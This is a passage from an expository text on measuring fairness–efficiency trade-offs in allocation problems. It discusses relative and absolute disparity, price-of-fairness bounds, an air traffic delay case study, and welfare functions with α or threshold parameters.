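Singh and colleagues advise against the combinations with a constant relative gap, especially relative disparity in costs that fall as the supply grows. They consider absolute disparity more robust because it gives the same result for benefits and costs. Their objection is weaker for need-based benefits, because giving everything to one group is just as one-sided with twenty units as with two. They say in their own appendix that the constant relative score accurately reflects that case.

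They also see a role for relative measures. A statement such as "this group gets half the average benefit" makes sense even when the units of benefit do not, and in some settings it may be closer to people's ethical judgements. The example with seconds is persuasive because a few seconds' delay harms nobody. But if child mortality falls from 200 to 20 deaths per thousand in one group and from 100 to 10 in another, the gap shrinks by 90%, yet children in the first group are still twice as likely to die.

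Health researchers have debated the same choice for years. *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* (Houweling, Kunst and colleagues, 2007) compared rich and poor households in 43 low- and middle-income countries. In Brazil, poor women were more than 20 times as likely as rich women to give birth without a skilled attendant, but rich women were only 1.38 times as likely as poor women to have one. Attendance rates of 98.6% for rich women and 71.5% for poor women, for example, would produce both ratios. The correlation between country rankings by the two ratios was −0.47, so countries that looked more equal by one ratio tended to look less equal by the other.

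Lambert and Zheng (2010), in *On the Consistent Measurement of Attainment and Shortfall Inequality*, show that this problem affects every relative index. Absolute comparisons avoid it because replacing each benefit with its shortfall from a maximum reverses the sign of every difference but doesn't change its size. A later paper, *Consistent comparisons of attainment and shortfall inequality*, responds that it is reasonable to require benefits and shortfalls to give the same ranking, but unnecessary to require the same formula for both. An analyst could pair a relative measure for benefits with a different, matching measure for shortfalls.

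Absolute disparity also has a weakness, because the largest possible gap depends on the overall level. If 90% of children in a country are vaccinated and half the population is poor, the gap between rich and poor cannot exceed 20 percentage points. Houweling and colleagues found small gaps at very low and very high levels of care and larger ones in between. Bangladesh had a gap of only 17 points in skilled attendance at birth, but overall attendance was just 8%. Comparisons at a similar level are more informative. Attendance was about 55% in both Malawi and Peru, but the gap was 23 points in Malawi and 60 in Peru. Houweling and colleagues conclude that both kinds of measure are useful if the analyst takes the overall level into account.

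### When there are too few places

With homogeneous utilities, the conflict between efficiency and equity either grows or shrinks steadily as the amount of resource increases. With all-or-nothing places, such as scholarships or follow-up appointments, the conflict can grow and then shrink, because there is none when there are no places or enough for everyone.

Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-constrained Fairness*, study this case with classifiers. They fix the share $r$ of people who can be selected and ask how much worse the selection becomes when it has to treat groups equally. Since the number of places is fixed, equality requires swaps: a share $p$ of the population loses a place and an equal share gains one. Let $b$ be the share of people who truly qualify. Recall, the share of qualified people who are selected, can then fall by at most $p/b$. With two groups, $p$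 cannot exceed $r$, $1-r$ or the share $g$ of the smaller group, so

$$\text{loss of recall} \;\le\; \frac{\min(r,\,1-r,\,g)}{b}.$$

Suppose 30% of people qualify and the smaller group is not the limiting factor. Fairness can then lower recall by at most 0.17, whether there are places for 95% of people or for 5%. But with places for only 5%, recall can't be higher than 0.17 to begin with, so the bound allows a loss that is small in absolute terms to eliminate recall entirely.

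Goethals and colleagues measured how much equality reduced precision, the share of selected people who qualify. On four of six datasets, the loss was largest when few people could be selected. On the Dutch dataset it peaked at medium selection rates, and on the Law dataset at high ones. An average over all rates would hide these differences, and a curve computed at one level of supply does not reliably predict the curve at another.

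A tight resource limit can also make sweeping the weights less informative. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) varied the weights on its objectives when choosing cut-offs for interventions. Without a capacity limit, the method found 98% to 99% of the people who needed help, but used about four times the available budget. With the limit, capacity determined the cut-off for most combinations of weights. If changing the weights barely changes the result, the budget may be the reason, and the planner might learn more from varying the capacity.

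More capacity can also make small departures from equality more valuable. *Sequential Fair Allocation With Replenishments* (2025) considers a stock that donations replenish over time. In the basic setting, with one resource and identical recipients, the inefficiency of the best fixed and perfectly equal share falls in proportion to $1/M$ as the capacity $M$ grows. Allowing limited differences in what recipients get makes it fall exponentially.

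### Accuracy, profit and benefit to applicants

Changing whose utility counts can alter the curve more than changing a formula. Gupta and colleagues show this with the German credit dataset of 1,000 loan applications. They define efficiency as the lender's expected profit and fairness in terms of the benefits to male and female applicants.

With separate cut-offs for men and women, the lender could keep about 98% of its maximum utility under a criterion based only on the worse-off group, but less than 75% if it removed the inequality between the groups entirely. Levelling down may explain the difference, because closing the gap can require the lender to refuse profitable loans that applicants in the better-off group want. The worst-off criterion never requires this.

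Gupta and colleagues also measured lending policies by accuracy and by a fairness criterion that compares how often each group's creditworthy applicants get a loan. They found the policies that could not be improved on one measure without getting worse on the other, then calculated the profit and applicant benefit of each. These policies covered only a small part of the possible trade-offs between profit and applicant benefit, and other policies often did better on those measures.

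The cut-offs show why. Accuracy treats both kinds of error alike, so the most accurate policy lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. In the experimental setup, a default costs the lender only 1% of the loan. If the interest came to 9%, lending would be profitable at any chance above 10%. An applicant gains 10 points from a loan they repay and loses 5 from a default, or loses 1 from a refusal if they would have repaid. With a chance $q$ of repaying, the loan is better for them on average if

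$$10q - 5(1-q) > -q, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q > 0.31.$$

Between 31% and 50%, the most accurate policy therefore refuses loans that would benefit both sides on average.

These numbers depend on the assumed costs and benefits, which Gupta and colleagues describe as illustrative. If a default cost the lender half the loan, lending at the same 9% interest would be profitable only when the probability of repayment was above 85%, and approving loans to maximize accuracy would be too lenient. The exact percentages also deserve little weight because the prediction model was 98% accurate on the training data but only 72% on the test data.

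The fairness criterion also affects how much a lender loses by using one cut-off for everyone, as the law may require. Gupta and colleagues scored each set of policies by its hypervolume, as a share of the largest possible area. On the test data, replacing the shared cut-off with a separate one for each group raised the score from 0.29 to 0.63 when fairness meant equal benefits, but only from 0.80 to 0.98 when it meant the benefit to the worse-off group.

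### Baselines

An analyst needs to choose a baseline as well as choosing between differences and ratios. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* compares people's utility with what they would get from their worst or their best available service. It uses both a difference and a ratio for each baseline, which gives four measures.

One of the paper's simulations assigns three services at random to two groups. Their average utilities from the services are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in the first group, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.63 in the second. Using these averages, the four measures come out as follows:

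| Measure | First group | Second group | Group that appears favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility minus worst | 0.10 | 0.11 | Second |
| Best minus utility | 0.10 | 0.12 | First |
| Utility ÷ worst | 1.50 | 1.28 | First |
| Utility ÷ best | 0.75 | 0.81 | Second |

The two differences conflict because each person's gain over the worst service and shortfall from the best one add up to the distance between the best and the worst. If that distance is larger on average in one group, no allocation can give both groups the same average gain and the same average shortfall.

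The paper finds this conflict in records of 3,375 households that received transitional housing, rapid rehousing or emergency shelter. Utility is the estimated probability of not returning to homeless services within two years. The difference in utility between the best and the worst service averaged 0.07 for households without children and 0.04 for those with children. The actual allocation favoured households without children by 0.013 when measured by gains, but favoured households with children by 0.016 when measured by shortfalls. These add up to 0.029, which matches the 0.03 difference between the two groups' averages, apart from rounding.

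### How the groups are drawn

The same allocation can look equal or unequal depending on who counts as a group. Suppose four equally large groups have these average utilities:

| | With children | Without children |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 4 | 8 |
| Men | 8 | 4 |

Women and men both average 6, and so do people with and without children. Either comparison gives a gap of zero, but comparing the four combinations of gender and parental status gives a gap of 4.

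Splitting groups further cannot reduce the gap between the highest and lowest averages, because a group's average lies between the averages of its parts. Any cap on the gap therefore rules out at least as many allocations when the groups are finer, so the largest total under that cap stays the same or falls. A planner who adds categories should expect a less favourable frontier, even though nobody's utility has changed.

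In the housing data, people's needs differ widely within broad categories. Transitional housing was the best service for 68% of all households, but for only 16% of those with children. It was best for 95% of Black men, 80% of white men, 46% of Black women and 34% of white women. Among these narrower groups, which group the actual allocation favoured also depended on the baseline. It favoured Black men over white men when measured by gains, but white men over Black men when measured by shortfalls.

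The size of the disadvantaged group also affects the trade-off. When Goethals and colleagues randomly removed members of this group from the Adult income data, equality required a smaller loss of performance because fewer decisions had to change. Adding random errors to the data for everyone brought the groups' results closer together and also reduced this loss. The trade-off looks milder in that case because the classifier has become worse at identifying qualified people in both groups. Adding errors only for the disadvantaged group increased the loss.

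## How much efficiency fairness can cost in the worst case

A computed curve shows how much efficiency is lost to fairness in one allocation problem. An air traffic regulator who must choose a rule before the next storm doesn't know which problem it will create, so they may want a limit on the loss that holds for every problem with the same number of airlines.

In 2011, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness*, defined the cost as the share of the largest possible total that a fair allocation loses:

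$$\text{price of fairness} = \frac{T_{\max} - T_{\text{fair}}}{T_{\max}}.$$

In the two-group example, the total falls from 20 to 13.33 when the groups become equal, so the price of fairness is one third. Singh and colleagues, among others, use the ratio $T_{\max}/T_{\text{fair}}$ instead, which is 1.5 in this case. A price of $p$ corresponds to a ratio of $1/(1-p)$.

### A limit that depends on the number of parties

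In 2012, Bertsimas and colleagues proved a bound on this price for α-fair allocations, where a higher α means more concern for the worse-off. They assume that the set of achievable utilities is compact (bounded, and including its own edge) and convex, so that any average of two achievable outcomes is also achievable. They also assume that all $n$ parties have the same maximum, meaning the most that each could get if the planner cared about nobody else. For every α above 0, the price of fairness is then at most

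$$1 - \min_{1 \le x \le n} \frac{x^{1+1/\alpha} + n - x}{x^{1+1/\alpha} + (n-x)\,x} \;=\; 1 - \Theta\!\left(n^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}\right).$$

The Θ means that, for large $n$, the share of the total that is guaranteed to remain shrinks in proportion to $n^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. At α = 1 it shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so quadrupling the number of parties roughly halves the guaranteed share. In the limit where only the worst-off count, it shrinks as $1/n$.

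For these two cases the minimum has a simple form. The bound is $1 - (2\sqrt n - 1)/n$ at α = 1 and $1 - 4n/(n+1)^2$ in the limit. Evaluating the formula gives:

| Parties | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8% | 8.6% | 9.7% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 25.0% | 29.9% | 36.0% |
| 10 | 33.7% | 46.8% | 56.3% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 64.3% | 81.0% | 90.0% | 96.1% |

Even the strictest rule in the family keeps almost nine-tenths of the total when there are two parties, but it may keep less than a twentieth when there are a hundred.

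### The network behind the bound

A network that Bertsimas and colleagues use as a near-worst case illustrates the formula. It is a line of $x$ links, each with a capacity of 1. It carries $x$ short connections, each using one link, and $n-x$ long connections, each using all the links. A connection's utility is its transmission rate, so each connection's maximum utility is 1.

The largest total is $x$, with every short connection at full rate and the long ones at zero. The α-fair allocation serves the long connections too, but gives each short one $x^{1/\alpha}$ times as much. Since one short connection and all the long ones share each link, the rates are

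$$u_{\text{long}} = \frac{1}{x^{1/\alpha} + n - x}, \qquad u_{\text{short}} = \frac{x^{1/\alpha}}{x^{1/\alpha} + n - x}.$$

Dividing the sum of all the rates by the largest possible total, $x$, gives the fraction in the theorem, so the worst network of this kind is the one whose $x$ minimizes that fraction. It has an intermediate number of links, because a long connection displaces little when there are few links, and when there are many, few of the $n$ connections are long, so fairness diverts less capacity to them. With nine connections and α = 1, the worst network has three links. The three short connections get 1/3 each and the six long ones get 1/9 each, so the total falls from 3 to 1.67, a loss of 44%.

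The bound is only nearly tight because a real network has a whole number of links, while the minimum in the theorem may fall at a fractional $x$. In other examples that Bertsimas and colleagues constructed, the loss was below the bound by 0.005 on average and by 0.023 at most.

Cao, Ding and Granot (2023), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, made the bound at α = 1 exact. (The max-min bound for equal maxima was already exact.) For two parties, this lowers the limit on the efficiency loss from 8.6% to 6.7%. In the worst case, one party uses 0.73 units of the resource per point of utility, the other uses 1, there is one unit to share, and neither can get more than 1 point. The largest total is 1.27, from utilities of (1, 0.27), while the α = 1 allocation gives (0.68, 0.5), for a total of 1.18. For ten parties, the limit falls only from 46.8% to 46.7%.

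### When the maxima differ

In the two-group example, group A can reach 20 but group B only 10, so the theorem doesn't apply. Bertsimas and colleagues also give a bound for unequal maxima, which depends on the ratio $R$ of the largest maximum to the smallest:

$$1 - \min_{1 \le x \le n} \frac{R^{1/\alpha} x^{1+1/\alpha} + n - x}{R^{1/\alpha} x^{1+1/\alpha} + (n-x)\,R\,x}.$$

With $n = 2$, $R = 2$ and α = 1, the fraction is $\frac{x}{2} + \frac{1}{2x} - \frac14$. Its minimum is 0.75, at $x = 1$, so the bound is 25%. The actual loss is also 25%, because the α = 1 allocation gives each group five units and the total falls from 20 to 15. The example is therefore a worst case. By the exact formula of Cao and colleagues, too, no convex problem with maxima of 20 and 10 can lose more at α = 1.

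The loss grows with the difference in yields. If each unit brought A $c$ points instead of 2, an equal split of the units would lose a share of $(1 - 1/c)/2$, which approaches one half as $c$ grows. For $n$ parties, Cao and colleagues prove that the limit at α = 1 is $1 - 1/n$, which the loss approaches when one party's maximum is much larger than all the others.

Dividing each group's utility by its maximum would satisfy the theorem's assumption, but would also change what the price measures. An allocation of five units each loses 25% in the original units but nothing on the normalised scale. *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* (2026) shows a similar effect by tripling the recorded costs of one of two agents who share a unit of charge. This changes the allocation with the best total and the one that favours the worst-off, but not the Nash bargaining solution, which corresponds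 to α = 1.

Bertsimas and colleagues defend equal maxima by arguing that analysts commonly normalise utilities to make them comparable. Cao and colleagues reply that life-years, minutes of delay and money already have a meaning, so an analyst cannot rescale them freely. This objection is convincing for organ allocation, because a bound of 8.6% on the loss of normalised utility does not limit the loss of life-years to 8.6%.

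### Indivisible goods

If the set of achievable utilities is not convex, the efficiency loss can approach 100% even with two parties. In an example from Bertsimas and colleagues, the planner can either give everything to one party, which yields utilities of 1 and 0, or split the resource, which yields a tiny utility ε for each. The split is the better option under both the max-min rule and the product of utilities, so the total falls from 1 to 2ε. If ε is 0.01, the loss is 98%. If equal chances are fair enough, a coin toss for the whole resource avoids this loss, because each party has an expected utility of 0.5.

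The loss is smaller when the indivisible pieces are small. Nicosia, Pacifici and Pferschy (2015), in *Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource*, study two agents who each have their own items to fit into a shared capacity of 1. An agent's utility is the combined size of its items that fit. Let $s$ be the largest size an item may have. Under the max-min rule, the worst-case price is:

- $2 - 1/s$ if $s$ is between 2/3 and 1, so 75% for items of up to 0.8;
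- 50% if $s$ is between 1/2 and 2/3;
- at most $s$ if $s$ is 1/2 or less, so 10% for items of up to 0.1.

The last limit holds because total utility equals the capacity in use. If the unused capacity were larger than $s$, another item would fit, and adding it would help one agent without hurting the other.

The efficiency loss from proportional fairness has a bound that doesn't require convexity. An allocation with utilities $u_j$ is proportionally fair if no alternative with utilities $v_j$ gives a positive sum of percentage changes in utility. For $k$ agents, this means $\sum_j v_j/u_j \le k$. No agent can then get more than $k$ times $u_j$ in any alternative, so no alternative has more than $k$ times the total utility. The loss is therefore at most a fraction $(k-1)/k$ of the maximum total utility. With indivisible items, however, a proportionally fair allocation may not exist.

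Restricting who can receive each item can also help. Li, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Settling PROPm and PROPavg in Graphical Resource Allocation*, consider items that each have exactly two possible recipients, such as a course that only two instructors are qualified to teach. Their fairness condition, PROPm, requires each agent's bundle to be worth at least half the value the agent places on all the items open to it, if necessary after adding one item it lost. The added item is chosen by finding the least valuable item the agent lost to each rival and taking the most valuable of these.

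With two recipients, the price of PROPm, as a ratio, is exactly 2, so some fair allocation always achieves at least half the largest possible total. The proof constructs a fair allocation that stays fair if every contested item goes to the other recipient instead. Across these two allocations, each recipient gets every contested item once, so the two totals add up to at least the largest possible total, and one of them must be at least half of it. With $n$ recipients, the worst-case ratio for several comparable conditions grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt n$.

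This ratio uses the most efficient allocation that satisfies the fairness condition, whereas the α-fair price uses the one allocation that a given α selects. A planner may not be able to find the most efficient fair allocation because the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time.

### The price of efficiency

A planner who lowers α to protect the total may hurt the worst-off party. Bertsimas and colleagues measure this by the price of efficiency, which is the share of the highest achievable minimum utility that the worst-off party loses:

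$$\text{price of efficiency} = \frac{m_{\max} - m_\alpha}{m_{\max}}.$$

Here $m_\alpha$ is the minimum utility in the α-fair allocation and $m_{\max}$ is the largest minimum utility that any allocation achieves. In the two-group example, B gets 5 at α = 1 instead of 6.67, so the price of efficiency is 25%, the same as the price of fairness.

For convex problems in which every party has the same maximum utility, the worst-case price of efficiency is $1 - \Theta(n^{-1/\alpha})$. At α = 1, the exact bound is $(1 - 1/n)^2$, or 25% for two parties and 81% for ten. In this worst case, serving $n-1$ of the parties takes few resources and serving the remaining one takes many. Raising α lowers this bound but raises the bound on the price of fairness, so Bertsimas and colleagues propose using the two bounds together to choose α.

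### Air traffic delays

They tested the idea in their air traffic study, using data from two days of severe weather, 13 May 2005 and 27 July 2006. Each airline's utility was the delay it avoided, with a minute of delay in the air counting as 1.5 minutes on the ground. The four airlines' maximum utilities were nearly equal, so the theorems apply at least approximately. The table shows the savings for 13 May 2005 and the bounds for four parties.

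| α | Total saved (minutes) | Saved by the worst-off airline | Price of fairness | Bound | Price of efficiency | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,230 | 0 | 0% | – | 100% | – |
| 0.5 | 4,020 | 802.5 | 5.0% | 18.3% | 17.1% | 82.5% |
| 1 | 3,952.5 | 892.5 | 6.6% | 25.0% | 7.8% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 3,907.5 | 930 | 7.6% | 29.9% | 3.9% | 32.0% |
| ∞ | 3,870 | 967.5 | 8.5% | 36.0% | 0% | 0% |

Maximising the total saving gave one airline more than half of it and another nothing, even though the second airline had almost 14,000 minutes of delay. Giving all four airlines the same saving reduced the total by 8.5%. On the day in 2006, the reduction was 5.6%.

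The price of fairness was higher when Bertsimas and colleagues counted passengers' delays instead of flights'. Two of the airlines carried about 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as the others, so their maxima were higher. On the 2005 day, the price of fairness was 14% at α = 0.5, 23% at α = 1 and 31% as α goes to infinity. The formula for unequal maxima gives upper bounds of 26%, 37% and 53%, respectively.

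Bertsimas and colleagues suggest two ways to choose α from the bounds, one of which is to set a tolerance for loss. For a planner who accepts a 20% drop in the minimum utility, they recommend an α of about 3. For a planner who accepts a 20% loss of total utility, they suggest about 1 in their general discussion but 0.5 in the case study. The formula supports the lower figure, because the bound for four parties is already 25% at α = 1 and reaches 20% just below α = 0.6.

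The other way is to balance the two prices, which gives α = 2, where the bounds are 29.9% and 32.0%. On the 2005 flight data, α = 2 gave up 7.6% of the total and left the worst-off airline within 4% of its best possible outcome. Someone who had seen the actual curve might have balanced the prices at α = 1 instead, but would have given up only one percentage point less of the total.

### What the bound says about a measured curve

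One reason to use bounds instead of past data is political. A curve based on past days depends on which days the analyst includes, and airlines would argue for the days that suit them. Past days may also be a poor guide to an unprecedented storm. A bound avoids both problems because it needs only the number of parties and, if their maxima differ, the ratio between those maxima.

But the bound can also make a planner too cautious. If the planner limits the efficiency loss to 20%, the bound allows an α of about 0.5, although full equality would have reduced efficiency by only 8.5% on the 2005 flight data. The worst-off airline would have saved 165 minutes less than it could have. For passengers' delays, the bound at α = 0.5 is 26%, so guaranteeing the 20% limit would require an α of about a third, even though the measured losses at 0.5 were only about 15%.

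Bounds at several values of α come from different problems, so together they are not a trade-off curve, though they may look like one. For four parties at α = 2, the worst case for the minimum utility has three parties that need little of the resource per unit of utility and one that needs much more. The first three are already at their maximum utilities, so the α-fair allocation also has the largest total and the price of fairness is zero. In the network with two links, the price of fairness is 29.3% but the price of efficiency is only 12.1%. A planner who chooses α = 2 to balance two losses of about 30% is therefore balancing losses that occur in different problems.

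The actual price of fairness may not rise with α, even though its bound does. Nicosia and colleagues show that a proportionally fair allocation never has a lower total than a max-min one when there are two agents, but can when there are three. Suppose the planner can choose utilities of (1, 2, 10), (1.1, 1.1, 13) or any mixture of the two. Under proportional fairness (α = 1), the planner maximizes the product of the utilities and chooses (1, 2, 10), with a total of 13. The max-min rule, which gives more priority to the worst-off agent, chooses (1.1, 1.1, 13). This raises the total to 15.2 but lowers the second agent's utility from 2 to 1.1.

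A bound is still useful for checking a computed curve. If an α-fair solution loses more efficiency than the bound allows, either the problem violates the theorems' assumptions or the solver has failed. This check does not apply to curves traced by varying the weight on a gap or variance penalty, because those solutions need not be α-fair.

Singh and colleagues object to the price of fairness even when an analyst measures it exactly. It compares only the most efficient allocation with the fairest one, so a planner cannot use it to choose a point between them. Suppose two problems both have a total of 100 at one end of the frontier and 80 at the other, so the price of fairness is 20% in both. If halving the inequality lowers the total by 2 in one problem and 15 in the other, a planner would have good reason to choose differently. In the air traffic results, moving from α = 0 to the intermediate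 point α = 0.5 lowered the total by 5% and gave the worst-off airline 83% of the largest saving it could have been guaranteed.

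## Choosing a point when the weight has no natural scale

A frontier shows which trade-offs are possible, but a planner still has to pick one. The fairness weight is a poor guide because its size depends on the units of utility and the form of the objective. Nobody knows from experience whether λ should be 0.1 or 1. Planners look for something they can judge, such as a loss of efficiency, a limit or a ratio between two people's outcomes, and find the matching point on the frontier.

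### Reading the slope as a price

A planner can choose a point using the slope of the frontier, which shows how much of the total is given up for each unit of equality gained. They start at the point with the largest total and move towards equality for as long as the next unit seems worth the loss. They do not need to set a weight in advance, because the point where they stop implies one.

In the two-group example, closing the gap by one unit always lowers the total by 1/3 of a unit, so stopping between the two ends makes sense only if closing the gap matters less as the gap narrows. For instance, if the planner values closing the next unit of the gap at 1/30 of the current gap, they will stop at a gap of 10, where that value is 1/3.

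The planner can judge the same trade-off more easily in terms of people, by deciding whether person A should lose 2 points so that person B can gain 1.

We can read the air traffic results from 13 May 2005 in a similar way, using the saving of the worst-off airline instead of a gap:

| Change in α | Total saving given up (minutes) | Gain to the worst-off airline (minutes) | Cost per minute gained |
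|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 210 | 802.5 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 67.5 | 90 | 0.75 |
| 1 to 2 | 45 | 37.5 | 1.20 |
| 2 to ∞ | 37.5 | 37.5 | 1.00 |

Few regulators would refuse the first step, which raises the worst-off airline's saving from nothing to 802.5 minutes and gives up a quarter of a minute for each minute gained. The later steps are harder to decide. A regulator can discuss these trade-offs with airlines that don't know what α is.

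A planner needs to compare distant points as well as neighbouring ones when the frontier dips below a straight line between two of its points. With the three indivisible plans, a planner willing to give up at most 0.5 of total per unit of gap would reject the move from the unequal plan to the middle one, which gives up 0.67. But the same planner would accept moving directly to the near-equal plan, which lowers the total by 6 and the gap by 18, or 0.33 per unit.

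### Setting a limit

Many people find it easier to set a limit than to choose a fairness weight. *Fair Influence Maximization* (Rahmattalabi, Jabbari and colleagues, 2020) recommends the first approach for public health and safety campaigns that spread information through a social network. The planner can train only a few "peer leaders", who pass the information to their contacts. Each community's utility is the expected share of its members who receive the information. Choosing the best-connected leaders reaches the most people but may miss isolated communities.

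Their objective is a form of α-fairness whose parameter equals 1 minus the usual α. A smaller value therefore means more aversion to inequality, and their −9 corresponds to an α of 10. They expect users to decide how large a gap between communities they will tolerate, and then choose the largest parameter value that keeps the gap within that limit, which is equivalent to choosing the smallest sufficient α.

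The case study concerned landslide warnings in Sitka, Alaska. Rahmattalabi and colleagues identified 5,940 residents in 16 communities, defined by age, politics and how settled people were in the town, and simulated the network from interview data. Varying the parameter reduced the gap from 26 percentage points to 4 but raised the loss of total reach from 5% to 36%.

These figures show the weakness of setting a limit on the gap before seeing the curve. In Sitka, a seemingly modest limit of 4 points between communities would have meant that over a third fewer people heard about the landslide risk. A limit on the loss of total outcome has the opposite problem, because it does not show how much more equality a slightly larger loss would allow. If the planner with three plans accepts a loss of at most 20%, the most equal plan allowed is the middle one, with a gap of 14. Accepting a loss of 30%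 would reduce the gap to 2.

Searching for the limit by adjusting α also assumes that the gap falls as α rises. Rahmattalabi and colleagues prove that when communities are connected, this kind of welfare function can score an allocation higher even though it has a larger gap and no more total reach. This can happen because helping one community changes what others receive. They saw no such case in the networks they tested. Computing several points before using bisection is still safer, because bisection repeatedly halves the range of α and could otherwise settle on the wrong part of it.

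### Letting the shape of the curve decide

Some analysts look for a "knee", a point up to which narrowing the gap lowers the total only slightly and beyond which it lowers the total much more. A sharp bend is useful because planners with different values would all choose it. With ten indivisible units, for example, the corner at a gap of 2 and a total of 14 is the best choice for anyone who values a one-unit reduction in the gap at between 1/3 and 1 unit of the total.

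On a smoother curve, analysts need a formula to locate the knee. One option is the point nearest to the ideal, an unattainable outcome that combines the largest total with the lowest inequality. Another is the point farthest from the chord, the straight line between the ends of the frontier. The two-group example shows how much these rules depend on the way the analyst draws the plot:

| Rule | Axes | Gap at the chosen point |
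|---|---|---|
| Nearest to the ideal | Total and gap | 2 |
| Nearest to the ideal | Mean and gap | 0.54 |
| Nearest to the ideal | Total and gap, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 10 |
| Farthest from the chord | Total and variance | 10 |
| Farthest from the chord | Total and standard deviation | No answer |

The frontier between total and gap is a straight line, so its shape gives no reason to prefer any point between the ends. The nearest-point rule still selects one, but that point changes when the total is replaced with the mean.

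The point of greatest curvature also moves. Suppose the total on another frontier is 10 plus twice the natural logarithm of the gap. The curve bends most sharply at a gap of 1.41 if the analyst plots the total of the two groups, but at 0.71 if the analyst plots their mean.

Rescaling an axis does not change which point is farthest from the chord. At that point, the frontier has the same slope as the chord, and rescaling multiplies both slopes by the same factor. The rule therefore selects the same point as a sweep that gives equal weight to the normalised total and the normalised inequality. The rule fails if the standard deviation replaces the variance, because the frontier is then straight and every point lies on the chord.

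The chord also depends on outcomes that the planner would never choose. When applied to the variance, the rule selects a gap of 10. If a law ruled out gaps above 10, the rule would select a gap of 5, even though a gap of 10 would still be allowed. With the Gini coefficient, the frontier lies below the chord, so an analyst who ignores the direction of the distance picks a point that no weight would select.

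### What a value of α commits the planner to

A parameter is easier to choose if it has a meaning outside the formula. Under α-fairness, a small gain to a person at utility $u_i$ offsets a loss to a better-off person at $u_j$ that is

$$\left(\frac{u_j}{u_i}\right)^{\alpha}$$

times as large, as Chen and Hooker point out. If one person has twice the utility of the other, one unit for the worse-off offsets a loss of 2 units at α = 1 and 4 units at α = 2.

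The economist Arthur Okun described the same trade-off in 1975 with a "leaky bucket" that carries money from the rich to the poor and loses some on the way. He asked how much leakage people would accept. When α = 2 and one side has twice the other's utility, a transfer to the worse-off side is worthwhile if at least a quarter of it arrives. In the two-group example, A gives up 2 points for each point B gains, so half of A's loss always leaks. α determines how close the two utilities should get before the transfers stop.

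Park and Kim (2026), in *Computable Fairness*, trace this way of balancing efficiency and equity to Okun and the economist Anthony Atkinson. Atkinson's 1970 inequality index has a parameter ε that plays the same role as α. To calculate the index, we find the equal share that would be as good as the actual distribution. At ε = 2, utilities of (10, 5) are as good as 6.67 each. This is 11% below their mean of 7.5, so the index is 11%, the share of the total that a planner with this ε would give up to make the two utilities equal.

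A single value of α fixes the trade-off at every ratio between two people's shares. Someone may choose α = 2 because, when one person has twice as much as the other, it seems right for one unit gained by the worse-off person to offset four lost by the better-off. The same α implies that one unit offsets 100 when the ratio is 10, but only 1.21 when the ratio is 1.1. A planner should check several ratios from the actual problem before choosing a value. Chen and Hooker also object that α has no interpretation apart from its role in the welfare function, so it's not obvious which value suits an application.

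### A threshold in units of utility

Hooker and H. P. Williams proposed a different parameter in 2012, a threshold Δ in the same units as utility. For two parties, let $m$ be the lower utility and $g$ the gap between them. Their welfare function is then equivalent to

$$W = 2m + \max(g, \Delta).$$

This equals $2m + g$, the total, when the gap is at least Δ, and depends only on the worse-off party when the gap is smaller. The aim is to put the worse-off party first until helping it requires too large a sacrifice from the other.

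With two parties, Δ is exactly the largest loss in the total that the planner will accept to reach equality. An equal allocation that gives each party $e$ scores $2e + \Delta$, while an allocation with a total of $T$ and a gap of at least Δ scores $T$, so equality is better if $T - 2e < \Delta$. In the two-group example, equality lowers the total by 6.67. The solution therefore jumps from "everything to A" to equality when Δ passes 6.67, and no value of Δ selects a division in between.

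For more people, the function counts everyone within Δ of the worst-off person as if they were at that person's level:

$$W(u) = (n-1)\Delta + n\,u_{(1)} + \sum_i \max\big(u_i - u_{(1)} - \Delta,\; 0\big),$$

where $u_{(1)}$ is the lowest utility. Chen and Hooker consider Δ easier to interpret than a weight, because a planner can decide who is close enough to the worst-off to deserve priority without thinking about the formula.

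However, the function has two flaws. If Δ is 3 and the worst-off of three people has 0, the other two can each have anything from 0 to 3 without changing the score, so (0, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 3) tie. A transfer from a richer person to a poorer one can also lower the score. Moving from (0, 2, 5) to (0, 3, 4) lowers it from 8 to 7, because the function counts the third person's loss but not the second person's gain.

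Chen and Hooker correct this by solving a sequence of problems. They use the original function only to determine the lowest utility, then hold that utility fixed and maximise a second function that gives extra weight to the second-lowest utility, and so on. Once the next person is more than Δ above the worst-off, they maximise the total for everyone remaining. With three people, the second function gives a weight of 2 to the second-lowest utility and 1 to the highest, if the highest is beyond the threshold. Its value is 6 for (0, 2, 5) and 7 for (0, 3, 4), so it favours the transfer.

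Chen and Hooker prove that, for each function in the sequence, the score never falls if the planner takes equal small amounts from everyone above one level and divides the proceeds equally among everyone below another. This is a weaker property than counting every transfer from rich to poor as an improvement, which the repair does not do.

They tested both methods on a healthcare budget for 33 groups of patients, using data from Hooker and Williams. Each group either receives its treatment or does not, and utility is the expected number of quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) per patient. Twelve of the groups need kidney dialysis, which is expensive relative to the years of life it adds.

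| Δ (QALYs) | Average QALYs, original | Dialysis groups treated, original | Average QALYs, repaired | Dialysis groups treated, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.54 | 0 | 7.54 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 7.54 | 0 | 7.23 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.43 | 3 | 6.94 | 12 |
| 10 | 7.06 | 11 | 6.61 | 12 |
| 16 | 7.19 | 10 | 6.31 | 12 |

With the repaired method, the first dialysis patients receive treatment when Δ is only 0.3 QALYs. Most of them are almost as badly off as the worst-off patient, a fact the original method ignores. The trade-off is a lower average, partly because some heart patients with better prospects lose their pacemakers at high values of Δ. Chen and Hooker warn that the medical data are outdated, so the example compares the methods and should not guide real budgets.

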